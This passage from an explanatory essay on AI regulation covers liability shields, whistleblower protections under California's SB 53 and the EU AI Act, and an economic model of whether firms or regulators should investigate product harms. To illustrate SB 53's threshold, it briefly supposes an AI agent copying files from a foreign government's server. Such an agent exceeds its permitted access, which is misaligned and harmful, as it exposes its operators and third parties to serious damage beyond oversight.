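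Under Ball's proposal, AI developers that opted in to private certification would have to meet a higher standard of care in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But lawsuits also bring out internal documents, so the protection could remove a source of independent evidence unless the certifying bodies obtained the same documents. The protection would not cover an incident like the Medicare breach, which did not involve misuse by a customer.

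### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblowers make leniency work better because they raise the chance that a regulator will discover what a firm has hidden. In the calculation above, doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Either change leads the firm to report more and gives it more reason to prevent events. A contractor's former inspector exposed TEPCO's falsified records, and the Southwest case depended on the FAA's own staff.

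AI laws protect whistleblowers unevenly. California's SB 53, unlike New York's law, forbids large developers from punishing covered employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of SB 53. Because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, an engineer who saw an agent copy files from a foreign government's server could not be sure of protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel.

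Companies reasonably object that employees may misunderstand what they see or reveal trade secrets. A confidential channel to a regulator addresses most of this concern, because the regulator can check a claim before anyone publishes it. The channel helps only if staff trust it. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees suggests that some staff may not know which conversations they can safely have with outsiders.

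### Should firms or regulators look for harm?

All these remedies help a regulator find out what a firm knows, but they do less about harms that nobody has yet investigated. In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus use an economic model to examine who should investigate those harms.

In the model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and studying whether it is harmful. More study raises the chance of discovering harm but lowers the product's chance of success. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market, and more thorough investigations cost more. The law determines how large a fine the regulator can impose for a proven harm, how much it can spend on investigation, and whether it can ban a product without proof.

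The efficient arrangement gives most of the work to whichever side can do it more cheaply. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should lead in aerospace, where innovation needs scarce talent and methods for assessing harm are well established, and that firms should lead in digital platforms, where regulators find harms expensive to assess. The Boeing 737 MAX is a difficult case for the aerospace suggestion, since the FAA understood the crucial software poorly until after a crash.

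In the model, rules that make the regulator act efficiently give the firm no reason to study harm.

- If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value, an efficient regulator leaves the product on sale when nobody knows how harmful it is. Evidence of harm could only bring the firm a fine or a ban, so it prefers not to look.
- If the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes that the harm is tolerable. The firm would then like to produce the evidence. But in this case the regulator investigates enough only if it can fine the firm its entire profit on a product it allows, so the firm gains nothing by proving its case.

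To get firms to study harm, a government has to accept worse decisions by the regulator, such as some unjustified bans. In a numerical example where the product is worth 2 to society, this is worthwhile only once the expected harm reaches about 1.65. The best rules then allow bans without proof and leave the firm some profit if it reveals the harm, which leads the firm to devote 38% of its resources to studying harm. At an expected harm of 1.49, an all-powerful planner would want the firm to devote 40%, but under the best achievable rules the firm devotes none.

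Competition also affects how much firms study harm. In another example, a firm with no rival devotes 47.5% of its resources to this research. When two firms race for the whole market, each devotes nothing if the one that invests more in development nearly always wins. If luck plays a large part in who wins, each devotes about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them uncovers the harm rises to 52%. Frontier AI may be closer to the first kind of race, although nobody has measured this.

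Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. It assumes that a product can't easily be modified once its harm is known, as with asbestos or a banned sweetener, but developers can retrain an AI system or restrict its use. It also leaves out inspection before launch, although government institutes already test some AI systems at that stage. According to the paper, technologies whose abilities appear suddenly as they grow may break one of the model's mathematical assumptions, in which case it would no longer predict a single outcome.

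The most important assumption here is that whatever the firm learns becomes public. TEPCO, GM and Boeing did not pass on some of what they learned, or passed it on without the explanation that mattered. Figueroa and colleagues expect that if firms could hide their findings, regulators would become more cautious and readier to investigate or ban. That caution could discourage a firm from studying harm, or encourage it to do so in the hope of avoiding a ban.
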